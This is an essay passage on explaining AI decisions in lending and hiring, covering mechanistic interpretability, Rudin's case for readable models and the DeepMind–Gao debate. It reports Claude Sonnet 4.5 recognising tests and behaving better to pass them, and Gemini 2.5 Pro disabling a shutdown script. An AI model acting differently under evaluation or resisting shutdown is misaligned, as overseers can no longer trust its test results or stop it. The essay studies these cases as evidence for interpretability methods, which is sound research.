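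An explanation can also mislead without being false. Smart and Kasirzadeh describe a model that recommends against hiring a candidate. One method identifies educational background as the main factor, a counterfactual explanation shows that changing the candidate's gender would have reversed the recommendation, and SHAP attributes the recommendation to a mix of work experience, interview performance and age. All three explanations could be accurate, but a firm that wants to reassure candidates will send the one about education. John-Mathews feared a similar outcome when developers choose explanations by users' reactions.

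Researchers who begin with the model can judge an explanation by a standard that does not depend on its audience. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the production of explanations that are, among other things, causal, falsifiable and about the model itself. If a researcher says that a group of activations makes a network reject applicants from one district, others can test the claim by switching those activations off. If the network still rejects those applicants at the same rate, that is evidence against the explanation, even if applicants find it satisfying.

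The strongest argument for starting from the model's internals is that nobody can set a goal of finding a fault they have not thought of. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a classifier told Christianity from atheism by words in the message headers, such as "Posting", which no list of aims would have included checking for. They used LIME, which does not examine the model's weights, so the example supports looking before choosing a goal more than it supports looking at internals. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives examples that do involve internals. In one, researchers discovered induction heads, components with which language models continue a pattern from earlier in a text, and the discovery led to better designs for a different type of network. However, these examples are about making models more capable rather than fairer.

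Starting from internals has difficulties of its own. Adebayo and colleagues found that image highlights can look plausible even when the network is untrained, and explanations from sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can have the same problem. So an explanation can come from inside the model and still be false. A large network also has billions of weights, far more than anyone could read, so even a researcher who claims to have no aim in mind has to decide which to look at first.

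### Building the model to be understood

Cynthia Rudin thinks people should not use black boxes at all for high-stakes decisions, so she rejects the choice between explaining them for an audience and explaining them from the inside. IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions* reports her main argument, that an explanation of a black box must be inaccurate somewhere, because a fully accurate one would make the black box unnecessary.

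Suppose the lender explains its neural network with a simple formula. If the formula agrees with the network on every application, the lender can use the formula instead of the network. If it agrees on 95 applications out of 100, it is wrong about the other five, and a refused applicant cannot tell whether theirs is one of the five.

This argument works well against explanations that imitate the whole model. It is less effective against a counterfactual explanation, which makes one narrow claim and can be exactly right. A lender may correctly tell an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and still need the network to assess everyone else. Rudin could fairly reply that one true sentence leaves most of the model unexplained, but that is a different argument.

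Her position also depends on readable models being accurate enough. A summary of her paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) reports that complicated models are often no more accurate than readable ones when the data are structured, like credit or criminal records, rather than free text.

Where a readable model is available, it largely removes the need to guess what people will ask. The lender can publish a points table without knowing whether readers will care about store cards, postcodes or the treatment of parents, and each reader can look up the part that concerns them. They may still be unable to judge the rule they find there.

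### A parallel dispute about AI safety

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have been having a similar argument. Their goals concern safety, such as finding out whether a powerful model deceives people or behaves differently when it recognises a test. Transparency, fairness and accountability play little part in their debate, so it is relevant here mainly as evidence about methods. It does overlap with the debate about social aims, though, as *EIS II*, a post on what safety researchers should mean by interpretability, quotes Krishnan's argument with approval.

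Around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely and was disappointed with the progress it and others had made. It now starts from a safety goal and chooses a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, a suitable task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model that shows it. The team tries the simplest methods first.

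Its leading example comes from Anthropic's usual tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran. The rate then rose to about 8%. The researchers needed only a very incomplete understanding of the model to do this.

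The team had less success with sparse autoencoders. It worked on them for much of 2024, judging them by how accurately they reproduced a network's activations, but could not tell how much a better score mattered. It then tried them on practical tasks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reports that they were good for finding unexpected hypotheses about what a model was doing, but that simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

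One critic of the announcement argued that curiosity produces the most important science, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, let alone limited themselves to work that would be useful within ten years. The critic also thought that safety researchers were settling for small improvements when they should be trying to understand intelligence. Others answered that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects that too many already do, because they enjoy it.

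In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI speaking only for himself, defended the older goal of fully understanding models. Gao argues that full understanding would help researchers choose between hypotheses that fit a model's behaviour equally well, and would be more likely to remain useful when future models differ from today's. He also points to progress since 2022, when researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model using over two dozen components with more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

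However, they get these results by training new models that are simple inside, so their work is partly a version of Rudin's proposal. The DeepMind team sees some progress on such models but no sign that they will become cheap enough to replace the most advanced ones. Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. One reply went further and called full understanding unattainable, because no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and being certain of the answer to even one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network.

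Neither side had won by late 2026. *AlgZoo* (January 2026), one of the posts that followed Gao's, is about models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had interpreted, which suggests that full understanding is far away. Critics of the pragmatic approach found a new example in NLAs, which use a language model to put another model's activations into words. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that such tools may improve a safety measure without adding to understanding, and quotes the developers' warning that the tool could describe structure that is not there. *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* reports that NLAs often confabulate but still considers them useful.

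A tool that turns a model's activations into fluent English would appeal to a lender that has to explain why it refuses loans. But some of the sentences would be false, and neither the lender nor the applicant would know which ones.

### Can people state their aims beforehand?

Much of the disagreement depends on whether people know what they are looking for. They often do. For example, a regulator who wants equal approval rates can write down that requirement before seeing the model. Nanda's results with sparse autoencoders also support naming the target where possible, because researchers can then use simpler methods that work better.

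But people leave things out, as Amsterdam left out parents when it tested Smart Check for bias. This case shows that a list of aims can be incomplete, but the journalists found the bias by counting decisions, so it doesn't show that an explanation would have filled the gap. The message headers and the success of sparse autoencoders at suggesting surprises are better evidence for inspecting the model first. Even then, a person has to recognise the surprise as a fault, which is easy with a message header but hard with a postcode.

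Researchers could test this directly. The DeepMind team describes an exercise in which Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and had other researchers try to find it. In a similar exercise, researchers could plant a bias in a lending model against some unusual group, such as people who have recently moved house, and give the model to two teams of auditors. One team would work from a list of groups and outcome statistics, and the other would begin with the model's internals. If the second team found the bias more often, or found other biases that nobody had planted, the case for starting from internals would be much stronger.

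### Are tests of behaviour enough?

The other disagreement is about whether people can check that a model meets their aim without examining its internals. For many purposes they can. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the hospital program by comparing its scores with patients' illness. The DeepMind team also didn't need to look at activations when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

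Sonnet 4.5 is the best evidence for starting from the model's internals, because its behaviour in tests was misleading and changing its activations revealed more. The evidence is not conclusive, because the DeepMind team warns that researchers must check whether such a change uncovers existing behaviour or produces it as a side effect. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, models passed a simple hiring test but failed a realistic one. This also shows that a test can mislead, but a better test of behaviour was enough to reveal the problem.

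Studying a model's internals does not give certainty either. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, also by Nanda, argues that the obstacles to drawing confident conclusions from internals seem no easier to overcome than the weaknesses of testing a model's behavior. Nanda recommends using interpretability as one safeguard among several.

How much this matters to a lender depends on its model. A points table, or a network that takes 23 numbers as input, gives the same score to the same application whether an auditor or a customer submits it. The lender could still cheat by swapping the model during an audit, but the model itself cannot detect the audit. A language model that processes whole application files might distinguish test applications from real ones, for instance because the invented applicants look too tidy, so a lender that uses one has more reason to want evidence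 from inside it.
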